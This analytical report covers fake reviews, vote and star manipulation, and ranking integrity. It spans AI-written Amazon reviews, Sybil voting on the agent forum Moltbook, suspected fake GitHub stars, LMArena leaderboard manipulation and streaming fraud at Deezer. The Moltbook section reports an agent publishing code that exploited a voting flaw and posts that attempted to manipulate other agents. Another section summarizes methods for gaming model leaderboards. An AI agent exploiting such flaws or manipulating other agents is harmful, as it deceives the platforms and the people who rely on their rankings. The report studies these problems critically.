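*Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2025) models how Amazon shoppers respond to reviews they only partly trust. In its simulations, fake reviews shifted sales from honest to dishonest sellers and ultimately harmed the platform. But the platform has a short-term incentive to leave them up. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the model implies that quietly removing fakes reduces revenue more than any other policy in the short run, because the platform loses income from the inflated sales and shoppers who don't know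 about the removals trust the ratings no more than before.

### What language models changed

A language model can write a review in seconds, but writing was never the main expense of a fake review on Amazon. In the $25 example, a model would save the seller almost none of the $19.37. Language models make more difference where a review requires no purchase, as on Yelp, or where the product is free, as with many apps.

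Language models also help more people write convincing reviews, because anyone can use one to produce fluent English. He et al. noted that sellers recruited reviewers in the United States partly because Amazon was more likely to filter reviews from bots or from workers with limited English.

*Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies of whether people or models could recognize fake reviews. Meng and colleagues took 25 real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and had OpenAI's o1 model write 25 more, telling it to imitate the style of real ones, including their mistakes.

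In the first study, 288 British adults judged all 50 reviews and were right 50.8% of the time. They accepted 65.8% of the real reviews and 64.2% of the fakes as real. Their accuracy leveled off at around 51.5% after about 35 reviews. Their average confidence was 67%, and people who knew more about language models did no better.

The second study gave the same task to seven leading models from early 2025, which scored between 36% and 50%. On average, the models caught only 9% of the fakes, compared with 35.8% for people. Grok-3 called every review real, which guarantees a score of 50% when half of them are. The o1 model judged each of its own 25 reviews three times and flagged a review only once in 75 attempts. DeepSeek-R1 caught 31% of the fakes but also rejected 61% of the real reviews.

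The third study looked at which reviews misled people and which misled the models. People tended to reject real reviews with high ratings and accept fake ones with low ratings, so a fake complaint about a competitor may be especially convincing. The models tended to treat long reviews as real, which helped them recognize long genuine reviews but also led them to accept long fakes. This analysis of the models excluded Grok-3.

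These correlations are only suggestive because they come from 25 real reviews and 25 fakes in one product category. The models are also several generations old. Newer models may be better at detecting fakes, but they can also write better ones.

### Why a trained detector can do much better

*Ghostwriters of the Marketplace* (Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach, 2026) reports much more success with a detector built for the task. The researchers generated 78,000 business reviews with six language models, using 50 prompts and 117 tones, and trained RoBERTa, a comparatively small language model, on them. On similar reviews, the detector reached an F1 score of 99.98%, which means it almost never missed a generated review or flagged a human one. It performed worse on RAID, a collection of other machine-generated and human text that includes Reddit posts, news and film reviews.

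This result is compatible with the one from Meng and colleagues because the two tests were very different. The people and models in "Hidden Persuaders" got no labeled examples or feedback. RoBERTa was trained on tens of thousands of labeled reviews and tested on reviews from the same models and prompts. It could learn statistical patterns that a reader would never notice, such as slight preferences for certain words. A different model or prompt produces different patterns, so some of what the detector learned no longer applies.

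A platform's situation falls somewhere between the two tests. It can train on its own reviews, but it doesn't know which model a cheat will use next, and it has few fakes whose origin it can be sure of. A score of 99.98% is therefore a poor guide to how many new fakes a detector would catch.

### How common AI-written reviews are

Two estimates that measure AI writing directly both come out at about 3%:

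- **Amazon best-sellers.** Spero (2025), in *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated*, reports that the detection company Pangram checked 30,000 reviews of 500 products. It identified 909 as AI-generated.
- **Home, legal and medical services.** ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?* describes a December 2024 analysis of 73 million reviews by the Transparency Company, a watchdog group. It was highly confident that AI had written all or part of 2.3 million of them. It considered nearly 14% of all the reviews likely to be fake, whether or not AI had written them.

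When AI-written reviews are rare, a detector's mistakes can greatly distort estimates of how common they are. Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI-written reviews and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If it flags 3% of all reviews, the true share of AI-written reviews is about 2.5%. If it wrongly flagged 3% of human reviews, it would flag 3% of reviews even on a site with no AI writing. If it flagged no human reviews but caught only half of the AI-written ones, the true share would be 6%. Reviews are often short, which makes mistakes more likely.

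Pangram's sample could also make the share look too high or too low. Spero told reporters that some AI-written reviews rise to the top of Amazon's listings because they look detailed and thoughtful, so front pages may contain a disproportionate number of them. But sellers of best-selling products may need fake reviews less than sellers of obscure ones do. Both estimates are more than a year old, and the share may have risen since.

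The 42% figure comes from the monitoring service Fakespot, which rated 42% of 720 million Amazon reviews "unreliable" between March and September 2020, according to The Star's *Amazon fake reviews reach holiday season levels during pandemic* (2020). That was two years before ChatGPT's release, and the figure was not an estimate of AI writing. NBC New York then reported that 42% of the reviews were "phony", a stronger claim. Crawde AI's *Why 42% of Amazon Reviews Are Fake in 2026* still uses the number and attributes it to "a recent study". The 40% figure in Birdeye's *State of Online Reviews 2026* (2026) is about businesses' replies to reviews, not the reviews themselves.

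The best estimate is that AI wrote a few percent of reviews in 2024 and 2025. Fake reviews of all kinds are more common. Meng and colleagues cite a 2023 British government study which found that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping sites was probably fake. Platforms' removal totals cannot establish how common fake reviews are. Amazon, for example, blocked or removed more than 275 million in 2024, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2026), but that total includes many that no shopper ever saw.

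### AI-written does not mean fake

An AI-written review can describe a real experience. ABC News reports that some non-native English speakers use AI to get the language right. Yelp requires reviewers to write their own text, but Amazon and Trustpilot allow AI-assisted reviews that reflect a genuine experience. The US rule against fake reviews likewise prohibits deception but not the use of a writing tool.

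Pangram's data show how hard it is for an outsider to tell honest reviews from dishonest ones. Of the AI-written reviews it found, 74% gave five stars, compared with 59% of the human-written ones, and 93% had the "Verified Purchase" label. Spero concluded that shoppers could no longer rely on the label. Sellers could have refunded those purchases, as in the Facebook groups, but many of the reviewers may have been satisfied customers who asked ChatGPT for help. An AI detector would also miss paid reviews written by people, so the share of AI-written reviews is a poor proxy for the share of dishonest ones.

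Readers seem to care more about whether a review is honest than about who wrote it. Knight, Bart and Yang (2025), in *Generative AI and the Perceived Quality of User-Generated Content*, showed people reviews with true or false authorship labels. Participants rated a review lower if they believed AI had written it, whether or not it had. The penalty largely disappeared when the researchers described the review as based on a verified experience.

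Knight and colleagues also found that Yelp and Amazon reviews classified by a detector as AI-written received fewer "useful" or "helpful" votes. Readers may have recognized AI writing more easily in these reviews than in those used by Meng and colleagues. The Yelp and Amazon reviews dated from 2023 or earlier, when AI text may have been easier to spot, and Meng and colleagues had deliberately made theirs look human.

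On Yelp, the penalty did not apply to reviewers with an "Elite" badge, which the site awards partly for the number and quality of their reviews. Knight and colleagues suggested that platforms expand such programs. However, Spero told reporters that many AI-written Yelp reviews seemed to come from people trying to earn that badge. If enough of them succeed, the badge will become less useful as a sign of honesty.

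### When an assistant reads the reviews

In a survey by the marketing company Omnisend, cited by Digital Commerce 360, 47% of US consumers had used AI for product research or recommendations in the second half of 2025. Amazon introduced AI-generated summaries of its reviews in 2023. According to an article in Retail TouchPoints, these summaries will become essentially useless if the share of fake reviews on product pages increases.

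That is only a prediction, but an example shows how fake reviews could distort a summary. Suppose 8 of a product's 50 reviews, or 16%, complain that its battery fails. If the seller adds 29 fake reviews, the complaints fall to about 10% of the total. A summary that includes only problems mentioned in at least 15% of reviews would then leave out the battery. Someone reading the reviews could still sort them by lowest rating and find all eight complaints.

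An assistant could avoid this by giving less weight to suspicious reviews. But the models Meng and colleagues tested missed most of the fakes even when asked to look for them, so they would have been little help. A platform's own assistant could also use purchase and account records, but an outside assistant may see only the text and star ratings. Researchers could measure the problem by adding known fakes to a product's reviews and checking how much an assistant's summary or recommendation changes.

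## Votes, stars and reputation scores

A vote on a forum takes only a click, whereas a fake review on Amazon costs the seller a product. Votes seldom earn money directly. They bring standing, such as a place at the top of a page or a large number beside a name, which the winner may then use to sell something or spread malware. An account can usually vote only once on each item, so an operator who needs *G* more votes needs *G* accounts. If accounts are free and there is no penalty for getting caught, even a place of little value is worth taking.

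### Registered and active agents on Moltbook

Moltbook is a forum modeled on Reddit that opened in late January 2026 for AI agents. People could read it, but only agents were supposed to post, comment and vote. The agents typically ran on OpenClaw. Owners installed a skill that told their agents to return at intervals and work through a checklist from the site. Upvotes raised a post's score and its author's karma, the reputation total on an agent's profile.

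On a site where every legitimate member is a bot, the important distinction is between independent agents and those that are part of a Sybil attack. Filtering out bots would remove all the legitimate members too.

*When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) reports that Moltbook hosted more than 1.5 million agents by the end of February. Researchers who collected its public posts saw far fewer agents. The datasets in *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) and *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) both end on February 5, while *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covers 40 days of the site.

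| Dataset | Period in 2026 | Active accounts | Posts | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | Launch to February 5 | 22,020 | 91,792 | 405,707 |
| Zhang and colleagues | January 28 to February 5 | 27,269 | 137,485 | 345,580 |
| 10a Labs | January 28 to February 13 | 39,500 | 228,684 | Not counted |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | January 27 to March 9 | 120,811 | 1,312,238 | 6.7 million |

The number of accounts with posts in the largest dataset is only about 8% of the number Moltbook had registered. Agents that only read or voted would not appear in it. The datasets are also incomplete, since the first two cover nearly the same days, but one has more posts and the other has more comments.

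The security company Wiz found Moltbook's database unprotected and traced its claimed 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 human accounts, an average of 88 agents each. Moltbook didn't limit how fast an owner could register agents. Most of the extra agents were probably idle. The agents that Li observed belonged to 18,651 accounts on X, so the average owner had only about 1.2 active agents. But one person could have controlled several of those X accounts, and 31% of the accounts had no followers.

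### Four accounts and a third of the comments

Four accounts wrote 131,399 of the comments in Li's dataset, or 32.4%, and one of them, EnronEnjoyer, wrote 46,074. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, so a single operator almost certainly ran them all. The accounts mostly chose new posts with few votes, where an early comment is easy to see.

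The 32% figure is unusually high because nearly all of the flood came on February 5, the last day of the dataset. The same comments would be only 2% of the 6.7 million that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected. The figure is evidence of what one operator could do in a day, but it is a poor estimate of how much of Moltbook's conversation was fake over its first six weeks.

Three of the four accounts also wrote some of the highest-scoring posts. Zhang and colleagues found that the top post, "NUCLEAR WAR", came from another account and had a score of 730,718. The next three, by SlimeZone, EnronEnjoyer and MilkMan, scored between 585,886 and 730,708. The top score was about 27 times the number of agents in the dataset. If each agent could vote once, almost half of all registered agents would have had to vote for that post.

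Repeated voting is a more likely explanation. Another agent had reported a flaw in the voting system and published working code that sent 50 votes at once. Nobody has shown that anyone used this flaw to raise the top posts' scores. Zerhoudi and colleagues, whose data cover the same days, found no post with more than 7,858 upvotes, so Moltbook may have corrected the scores or removed the posts before the researchers collected their data.

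The inflated scores can also mislead researchers. Zhang and colleagues reported that posts containing attacks, such as attempts to manipulate other agents, averaged a score of 309, compared with 51 for normal posts. They concluded that the platform rewarded attacks. But their attack category included the four top posts, whose scores total 2.77 million. Even if all 15,915 attacks they detected were separate posts, these four would account for more than half of the attack posts' total score.

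### Who held the karma

In the 40-day dataset, the top 1% of agents received 43.5% of upvotes on posts. The median agent had 1 karma and the average was 29. Five agents together held 551,000 karma, roughly a sixth of the total, although they had written an average of only ten posts each.

The agent with the most karma had about 235,000 points but only four posts. Even if each post had matched the highest upvote count in the dataset, the four together would have earned only about 31,000 votes. Zerhoudi and colleagues concluded that such karma came from outside the normal process, though it could also be left over from inflated votes or deleted posts. Either way, a reader could not treat it as a record of useful contributions.

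Votes also carried little information about posts. The correlation between a post's length and its upvotes was only 0.06, even though longer posts were much more likely to attract some response. Upvotes did rise with the number of comments (correlation 0.32), probably because visible posts attracted both.

Few agents voted. More than half of posts and 97% of comments received no upvotes, and downvotes on posts were only 0.6% as common as upvotes. The site's instructions encouraged agents to upvote good posts, but for a long time the checklist agents carried out did not include voting. Low turnout makes manipulation easy, because when the typical post has no votes, an operator with ten agents can lift a post above most others on the site.

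### How far people were behind it

People chose each agent's personality and instructions, and could tell it exactly what to post. 404 Media reported that the unprotected database let outsiders post as any agent. The number of posts that people directed is much harder to establish.

Li tried to use the timing of posts to distinguish autonomous agents from those prompted by humans. Agents on a schedule should post at regular intervals, while people intervene at irregular times. For each of the 7,807 agents with at least three posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals by their mean. The result was below 0.5 for 26.5% of agents, which Li took as a sign of autonomy, and above 1 for 36.8%, which suggested human prompting. The rest were ambiguous.

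Li then looked for the first agent to post about each of six subjects that had made Moltbook famous, including machine consciousness and a lobster-themed religion. None of the six agents was clearly autonomous. Three had irregular timing, one was ambiguous and two had posted too little to classify.

Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and then required owners to reconnect their agents. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after it returned, 88% had irregular timing, compared with 37% overall. This suggests that agents with irregular timing had more attentive owners, but it doesn't show that those owners wrote the posts.

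Irregular timing is weak evidence of human control because software can produce it too. If an agent checked the site every four hours and posted at random on one check in ten, the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean of the gaps between its posts would be √(1 − 0.1), or about 0.95. Li would class that as ambiguous even if nobody had touched the agent since setting it up. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 busiest persistent agents were irregular, but these agents worked in bursts far too fast for a person. One performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. Li measured only posts, while Zerhoudi and colleagues also measured comments, so the results are not directly comparable, but they show that a script's timing can be highly irregular.

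Li had no sample of posts known to come from people or from autonomous agents, so the error rate is unknown. There is good evidence that people inflated the registrations and ran the comment flood, and reasonable evidence that they started some of the famous stories. The share of ordinary posts that people directed is still unknown.

### Suspected fake stars on GitHub

GitHub is the main site where programmers share code in projects called repositories. A user can star a repository to bookmark it or show appreciation. Giving a star is free, but programmers use stars to choose software, and some investors use them to judge start-ups. Merchants sell stars, usually in batches of 50 or 100.

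Hao He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, searched the public record of 326 million stars that users gave between July 2019 and December 2024. Their software looked for two patterns:

- **Low activity.** An account stars one repository, does at most one other thing there on the same day, and never does anything else on GitHub.
- **Lockstep.** A group of at least 50 accounts stars at least ten of the same repositories. Each repository gets 25 or more stars from the group within 30 days.

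Merchants who sell fake stars have trouble avoiding the lockstep pattern, because customers expect stars promptly and accounts are worth reusing. That pattern accounted for 4.93 million of the 6 million suspected fake stars, and the low-activity pattern accounted for the rest.

These stars went to 26,254 repositories, but some of the owners may not have bought them, because fake accounts also star popular projects to look normal. The researchers therefore kept only repositories where suspected fake stars made up more than 10% of the total and spiked sharply in at least one month. That left 18,617 repositories, with 3.81 million suspected fake stars from about 301,000 accounts.

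The researchers tested the method on a malware campaign that others had already documented. It found 81% of the campaign's repositories and 76% of its accounts. About 90% of the suspected repositories had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample. This strongly suggests that something was wrong with them, but GitHub may have removed many for malware or piracy without knowing about the stars. Public data cannot prove that any particular star is fake.

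Suspected fakes never exceeded about 1% of stars in a month. But in July 2024, about one in six of the repositories that gained at least 50 stars that month had been part of a suspected campaign. Few repositories gain 50 stars in a month, so one small order of fake stars is enough to put a repository in that group. GitHub's own list of trending projects was less affected. Only 78 of the 18,617 repositories in suspected campaigns appeared in an archive of the list, although the archive covers just five programming languages.

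Most of the promoted repositories seem to have been malicious. The deleted ones often had names suggesting pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and similar repositories that survived contained malware. The researchers examined a random sample of 299 surviving repositories that had neither trended nor been linked to published software packages, and classed 31% as spam or phishing, 20% as tutorials or demonstrations and 15% as AI projects.

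The benefit of fake stars was small and brief. In a statistical model of monthly counts, 1% more fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars the next month and 0.03% more the month after. The same increase in real stars was associated with gains of 0.36% and 0.15%. After two months, repositories with more fake stars tended to gain slightly fewer real ones.

These are correlations, and an inexperienced developer might both buy stars and neglect the project, which would make the stars look more harmful than they were. The correlations still suggest that buying stars is a poor investment for a start-up that wants lasting users. Two months is long enough for a malware distributor, though, since 84% of the promoted repositories were active for less than ten days.

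### Ranking AI models by preference

Votes also rank AI models. On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, a user types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Developers advertise high rankings on this leaderboard, and the rankings can influence investors and customers.

A simple percentage of wins would favor models that happened to face weak opponents. The site therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model *i* a strength *θᵢ* and sets the probability that *i* beats *j* at

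1/(1 + e^−(*θᵢ* − *θⱼ*))

A computer finds the strengths that make the observed votes most likely. Suppose A beats B three times out of four, and B beats C two times out of three. The odds are 3 to 1 and 2 to 1, so the formula predicts that A would beat C with odds of 6 to 1, even if nobody has compared the two. The site converts the strengths to a scale like the one used for chess ratings, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

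This method uses votes efficiently, but it also lets a vote between two models affect the position of a third. If B starts losing to C, A's past win over B counts for less.

### How few votes decide first place

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. In an older Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two (0.003%) was enough. The top two models, both versions of GPT-4, were almost tied. In the two removed votes, the second-placed version had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such a loss lowers a rating more than a loss to an equal opponent, so removing these two had an unusually large effect.

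The researchers chose the two votes for their influence, and removing two others would not necessarily change the leader. A manipulator would also have to add votes instead of deleting other people's. In professional basketball ratings, removing 17 of 109,892 games was enough to change the top team. MT-bench, a test that used expert judges and carefully written questions, was much more stable, and changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes.

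In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) needed to remove five votes, or reverse three, to change the ranking in an Arena dataset of the same size. Both groups used approximate searches, so the difference between two and five removals matters little. Random changes to 30 votes barely affected the overall order. Producing a new order that was clear even after allowing for the margins of error took 13 times as many changes on average. Readers who treat models with overlapping margins as tied would avoid much of the problem.

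Deliberate manipulation can move a model much further. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, used a public set of more than 100,000 LMArena votes on 55 models. They studied three ways to promote a favored model:

- **Strategic voting** raised models by up to 20 places when the manipulator could add votes equal to about 10% of the total. Gains of two or three places often took less than 2%.
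- **Strategic nomination**, which means entering extra models that hurt the favorite's rivals, raised models by up to 15 places, although one to seven was more typical.
- **Strategic prompting**, which means asking questions that suit the favorite, also produced large gains, with the study putting the most that any one method could achieve at 15 to 20 places.

Combining the methods raised a model by up to 45 places. All of these tests used stored data, so the live site's defenses could not block the votes. An operator would also need many more votes to make up 10% of the votes on a larger board. The finding about nomination may be the most durable, because nomination can change the order even if every vote is honest.

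### Choosing which score to publish

Even when votes are honest, a developer can also raise its score by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, and that Google had tested ten between January and March 2025. It found no private tests by academic laboratories. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which makes competing models, and they disclosed this.

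The advantage comes partly from luck. Suppose the scores of several identical models differ only by bell-curve noise with standard deviation *σ*. On average, the best score of two will exceed the true score by 0.56*σ*, the best of ten by 1.54*σ* and the best of 27 by about 2*σ*. Singh and colleagues tried this on the live site by submitting the same Cohere model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. If those were 95% margins, *σ* was about 10, and a developer could expect to gain roughly 15 points from ten identical entries.

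Versions that really differ give a wider range of scores to choose from. Two variants of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The size of the gain in practice is less certain. One passage in the study gives about 100 points for ten versions in a simulation, while another gives about 50 points for 20.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the simulation because the simulated result depends on how much variation the researchers assumed. The company estimated that 50 tests with 3,000 votes would produce a gain of about 11 points, and that this gain would shrink to zero as new votes arrived. On the chess-style scale, 11 points means winning about 51.6% of the time instead of 50%. LMArena also noted that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so their scores were consistent with each other.

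The two sides are partly describing different score gains. New votes will remove the part of a gain that came from luck, as long as the model on the leaderboard stays the same, but not the part that came from choosing the version voters like best. LMArena considers this selection a benefit because, in its view, a good test should help developers find their best model. Selection is a benefit only to the extent that Arena votes reflect what users need elsewhere.

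Singh and colleagues offered some evidence that gains on the Arena may not carry over to other tasks. When they trained a model on more data from the Arena, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions from the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and does not show how people would have voted.

The company also denied favoritism. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit several versions if there was capacity, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere. But it agreed to state the rule more clearly. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it promised to label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes.

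### An AI system at the top of HackerOne

HackerOne runs programs in which companies pay outside researchers to find security flaws in their products. Its leaderboard ranks the researchers by reputation, which depends on the number and severity of the flaws they report. In June 2025, an AI system from the start-up XBOW reached first place in the US ranking. Its score was nearly 25% higher than the closest human's, according to TechSpot.

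XBOW's system rose on HackerOne's leaderboard through automated work rather than fake support. XBOW reports that the companies running the programs confirmed every submission as a real flaw. Its system used separate software to check whether a suspected flaw worked, since language models often report flaws that don't exist. TechRepublic's *AI Bug Hunter Sets Milestone By Claiming Top Spot on HackerOne's Leaderboard* says the system produced over 1,000 reports in a few months and that human staff reviewed them before submission, as HackerOne's rules required. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* counts only 285 vulnerabilities, perhaps because it covers a different period or stage of the process.

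The companies got what they wanted, since a flaw is just as worth fixing if a machine finds it. But the ranking became less useful as a list of the most skilled people. When every entrant was a person with roughly the same number of working hours, a high total was reasonable evidence of skill. Software can work on many products at once. If it finds flaws half as fast as a good researcher on each product but tests 50 at a time, it will find 25 times as many. The total is correct, but it no longer shows who would do better on a single difficult product.

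HackerOne kept its leaderboard, although some owners of other rankings have withdrawn theirs. It changed the display to show whether a result came from "solo expertise or collective collaboration", according to *Hacking in the Age of AI*, its interview with co-founder Michiel Prins. XBOW (2025) announced in August that it was no longer focused on climbing the ranking and would instead test customers' software before release.

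Ranking individuals separately from teams and companies is fairer to people who work alone, but it cannot fully restore the score's old meaning, because someone working alone can also run an AI system. Two researchers may have the same reputation score even though one found every flaw by hand and the other mostly checked a machine's reports.

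## Detecting, removing and punishing manipulation

Platforms and regulators mostly fight fake counts by detecting them, removing them and penalizing whoever produced them. These methods would not have moved XBOW off the top of HackerOne, because its reports described real flaws. They can work against fake audiences, though the figures companies publish rarely show how well.

### What a platform can look for

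In a log, a bot's play can look identical to a person's, so investigators have to examine what surrounds it.

*Account links* are details that supposedly separate accounts share, such as a device, an internet connection or a payment card. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) mentions models that look for fraud across customer accounts, devices and payment methods. Links are the most direct evidence of a Sybil attack because they lead to the operator as well as to the song or app, which the operator can replace. But families and student dormitories also share connections, and links reveal little about paid reviewers who each use their own phone.

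*Timing* can reveal software through a sudden spike in activity, a perfectly regular schedule or actions too fast for a person. These signs can appear on the first day of a campaign, but they can't distinguish a bought spike from one that followed a television appearance. A script's schedule can also be as irregular as a person's, as on Moltbook.

*Network structure* is the pattern of which accounts act on which items, such as the groups of GitHub accounts that starred the same projects. The pattern takes time to form, so a platform may recognize it only after the campaign has succeeded. It can also implicate project owners who bought no stars and honest groups of users, such as a class whose teacher told everyone to star the same ten projects.

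*Content* signals come from the item itself. Deezer, a French streaming service, scans audio for artifacts that music generators leave and listeners usually can't hear. According to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), each generator leaves different traces, so the software can also identify which one made a track. The scan works before anybody has played the track, but it shows only how the music was made. It can't show whether the plays are genuine, because bots can play songs by human bands and people can love machine-made ones. Detectors of AI-written reviews have the same limitation.

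A platform can combine all four kinds of evidence, but outside researchers usually cannot see account links. This is one reason the GitHub study called the fake stars it found "suspected".

### How much streaming fraud involves AI music

Deezer has published an unusual amount of data on AI-generated music. The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026) reports that fully AI-generated tracks rose from about 10% of daily uploads in January 2025 to 18% that April, 34% in November and 44% in April 2026. In June 2026 they passed 50% on peak days, at about 90,000 tracks a day. Deezer is probably not unusual, since Apple Music's executives say the share on their service is more than a third.

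AI tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer. The company judged up to 85% of those streams fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% of streams across its whole catalogue.

These percentages are enough to estimate how much of the fraud involves AI tracks. Out of every 10,000 streams, about 800 are fraudulent. AI tracks receive 100 to 300 of the 10,000, and 85% of those, or 85 to 255 streams, are fraudulent. AI tracks therefore account for about 11% to 32% of the fraud. The rest, at least two-thirds, involves music that Deezer does not classify as fully AI-generated.

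The estimate is rough, and the true share could be lower. "Up to 85%" is a maximum, and if the average were 60%, AI tracks would account for only 8% to 23% of the fraud. The fraud rates are for 2025, while the 1% to 3% range also describes 2026. Both rates include only the fraud that Deezer detected, so if it examines AI tracks more closely than others, the estimate will overstate their share.

The same figures imply that about 6% to 7% of streams of other music are fraudulent, so a stream of an AI track is still 12 to 15 times as likely to be fraudulent. The AI label is a useful warning sign, but a platform that checked only AI tracks would miss most bots.

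Deezer goes further and calls it "evident" that the primary purpose of uploading AI tracks is fraud. The 85% figure doesn't establish this, because it is a share of streams, not tracks. Suppose one uploader's bots play a single song 850 times, while 99 hobbyists upload one song each and get 150 real plays between them. Then 85% of the streams are fraudulent even though 99% of the tracks are honest. To support its claim, Deezer would need to report how many AI tracks received fraudulent plays.

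Some of the listening is also real. At least 15% of AI tracks' streams were not judged fraudulent, and Deezer (2026) reports that almost 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October already had at least one AI track in their playlists. That figure shows how widely AI music has spread, not how much people play it. Many may not have known, since 74% of streaming users in an accompanying survey believed they had none.

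### What Deezer's measures achieved

Deezer excludes AI tracks from its automatic recommendations and editorial playlists. Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) reports that the company excluded more than 42 million tracks between January 2025 and August 2026. Since June 2025 it has also labeled albums of AI music, and it plans to let listeners hide them from search results before the end of 2026. It pays nothing for streams it judges fraudulent, whether a person or AI made the song. In July 2026 it announced that it would delete AI tracks used for fraud and those that nobody had played for six months.

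Labels and exclusion from recommendations mainly limit mass-produced content, because they affect what real listeners find. They do little against a fake audience, since an operator can point bots directly at a song. Withholding payment protects the royalty pool. If Deezer had paid for all the fraudulent streams it found, every honest recipient would have lost 8% of their income. AI tracks would have accounted for at most about 2.6 percentage points of that loss.

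In April 2026, NE Herald quoted Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, saying the company had shown that AI-related fraud and dilution of payments could be reduced to a minimum. This is true almost by definition for the fraud that Deezer detects, because streams that don't count toward payments can't dilute them, but fraudulent streams that it misses still earn money.

Deezer also credits its exclusions with keeping real listening to AI music low. That explanation fits the figures, since AI music's share of uploads rose about fivefold while its share of streams stayed between 1% and 3%. But its share of streams could have tripled within that range, and most songs by unknown artists attract few listeners anyway. Deezer has a commercial interest in the claim, because it has sold its detection technology to other companies since January 2026. It could test the claim by leaving a random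 sample of AI tracks in its recommendations for a few months and comparing their plays with those of the excluded tracks.

### Why removal totals do not measure success

Other companies mostly publish the number of removals. Apple processed over 1.3 billion ratings and reviews in 2025 and blocked nearly 195 million of them, or 15%, as fraudulent. It also kept almost 11,500 apps off its charts and 7,800 out of its search results, and it rejected 1.1 billion attempts to create customer accounts. Those attempts outnumber the App Store's 850 million weekly visitors, but an operator whose software keeps retrying can add thousands of attempts to the total without ever opening an account.

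Apple blocked 195 million fake reviews but gives no estimate of how many it missed, so this figure doesn't tell us how many of the roughly 1.1 billion remaining reviews were fake. If people submitted 200 million fakes in total, Apple missed 5 million, or fewer than one in 200 of the remaining reviews. If they submitted 400 million, Apple missed 205 million, or nearly one in five.

Removal totals don't reliably show progress either. If a company removes twice as many fakes as the year before, it may have improved its detection, faced twice as many attacks or widened its definition of a fake. Amazon's 275 million blocked or removed reviews in 2024 and Spotify's 75 million deleted tracks are equally hard to interpret.

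A random audit would be more informative. Suppose Apple picked 1,000 published reviews at random, investigated each one thoroughly and found 40 fakes. It could estimate that 4% of published reviews were fake, give or take about 1.2 percentage points. That would be 44 million reviews, which would mean Apple had blocked roughly four-fifths of all fakes. A similar audit of the blocked reviews would show how many were honest. Investigators could still miss some fakes, because a paid review from a real customer may look genuine even to someone with full access to the records.

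Test purchases avoid this problem because the buyer knows which activity is fake. Farooqi and colleagues ran such a test with their voice-memo app, and Google failed to discount most of the installs they bought. A regulator could repeat the test every year and publish the share of purchased activity that survived. The result would apply only to the sellers the regulator had found.

A third measure is a product's sales rank before and after a removal, which shows whether the seller lost the advantage they had paid for. Amazon's March 2020 purge succeeded by this measure, but the company's deletions usually came after the seller had made the extra sales. A removal total includes those late deletions as successes.

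### When the flagged account is honest

Suppose a streaming service has 100,000 artists, of whom 1,000 buy bot plays. Its detector catches 90% of the buyers and wrongly flags 2% of the honest artists. It flags 900 buyers and 1,980 honest artists, so 69% of the artists it flags are innocent, even though it classifies 98% of all artists correctly.

The problem comes from the *base rate*, the share of artists who buy plays. If 20,000 of the 100,000 were buyers, the same detector would flag 18,000 buyers and 1,600 honest artists, so only 8% of the flags would be wrong. A service can therefore rely on a detector much more when it already has a reason to suspect the artists it is checking.

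A second check helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. With the same error rates, it would leave 810 buyers and about 40 honest artists flagged in the first example, so fewer than 5% of those flagged would be innocent, but it would miss another 90 buyers. Two checks that react to the same event protect honest artists much less, because a song that suddenly becomes popular abroad could trigger both an alarm for spikes and one for unusual locations.

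Deezer's test for AI music has a much easier task. The company estimates that it wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 human-made tracks and misses about two in 1,000 AI tracks. On a day with 90,000 uploads of each kind, that would mean at most nine false positives and about 180 misses. Nearly all the flags are correct because AI tracks are so common among new uploads. But if Deezer ran the same test on 100 million older recordings by people, it could wrongly flag up to 10,000 of them.

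The harm from wrongly penalizing an artist depends on the penalty. An artist who loses 2% of their streams to an overcautious filter may never notice. But if a platform mistakenly removes an album in the week of its release, the artist can lose the chart position and the recommendations that would have followed, and restoring the album a month later does not bring them back. It makes sense for a platform to discount individual plays on fairly weak evidence but to require much stronger evidence before it removes a release or closes an account.

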